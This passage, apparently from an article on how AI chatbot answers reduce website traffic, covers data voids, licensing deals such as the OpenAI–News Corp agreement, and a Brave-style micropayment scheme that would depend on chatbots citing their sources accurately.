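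This is a scenario, and fewer visits don't necessarily mean less information. Someone who wanted one date from a Wikipedia article may be just as well informed by a correct overview. The effects would also differ between sites. A tax-funded health service will probably keep its page about honey even if few people open it, while a local newspaper may have to drop a reporter. Sites that fill their pages with AI text can survive on fewer visitors because their costs are low.

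The danger is greatest for subjects that few people cover, where the closure of a few reliable sites could create a data void.

AI companies could pay websites for the content they use. Sadeddine and colleagues mention an agreement between OpenAI and News Corp, worth an estimated $250 million over five years, but a blogger or a small newspaper can hardly negotiate with every AI company. The researchers suggest that AI companies might learn from the web browser Brave, which gives site owners a small amount of cryptocurrency for each visit. For this to work, chatbots would have to cite their sources, and wrong citations would send money to the wrong sites. If an answer took its warning about honey from the health service but cited a blog post about vitamins, the blogger would get the money.
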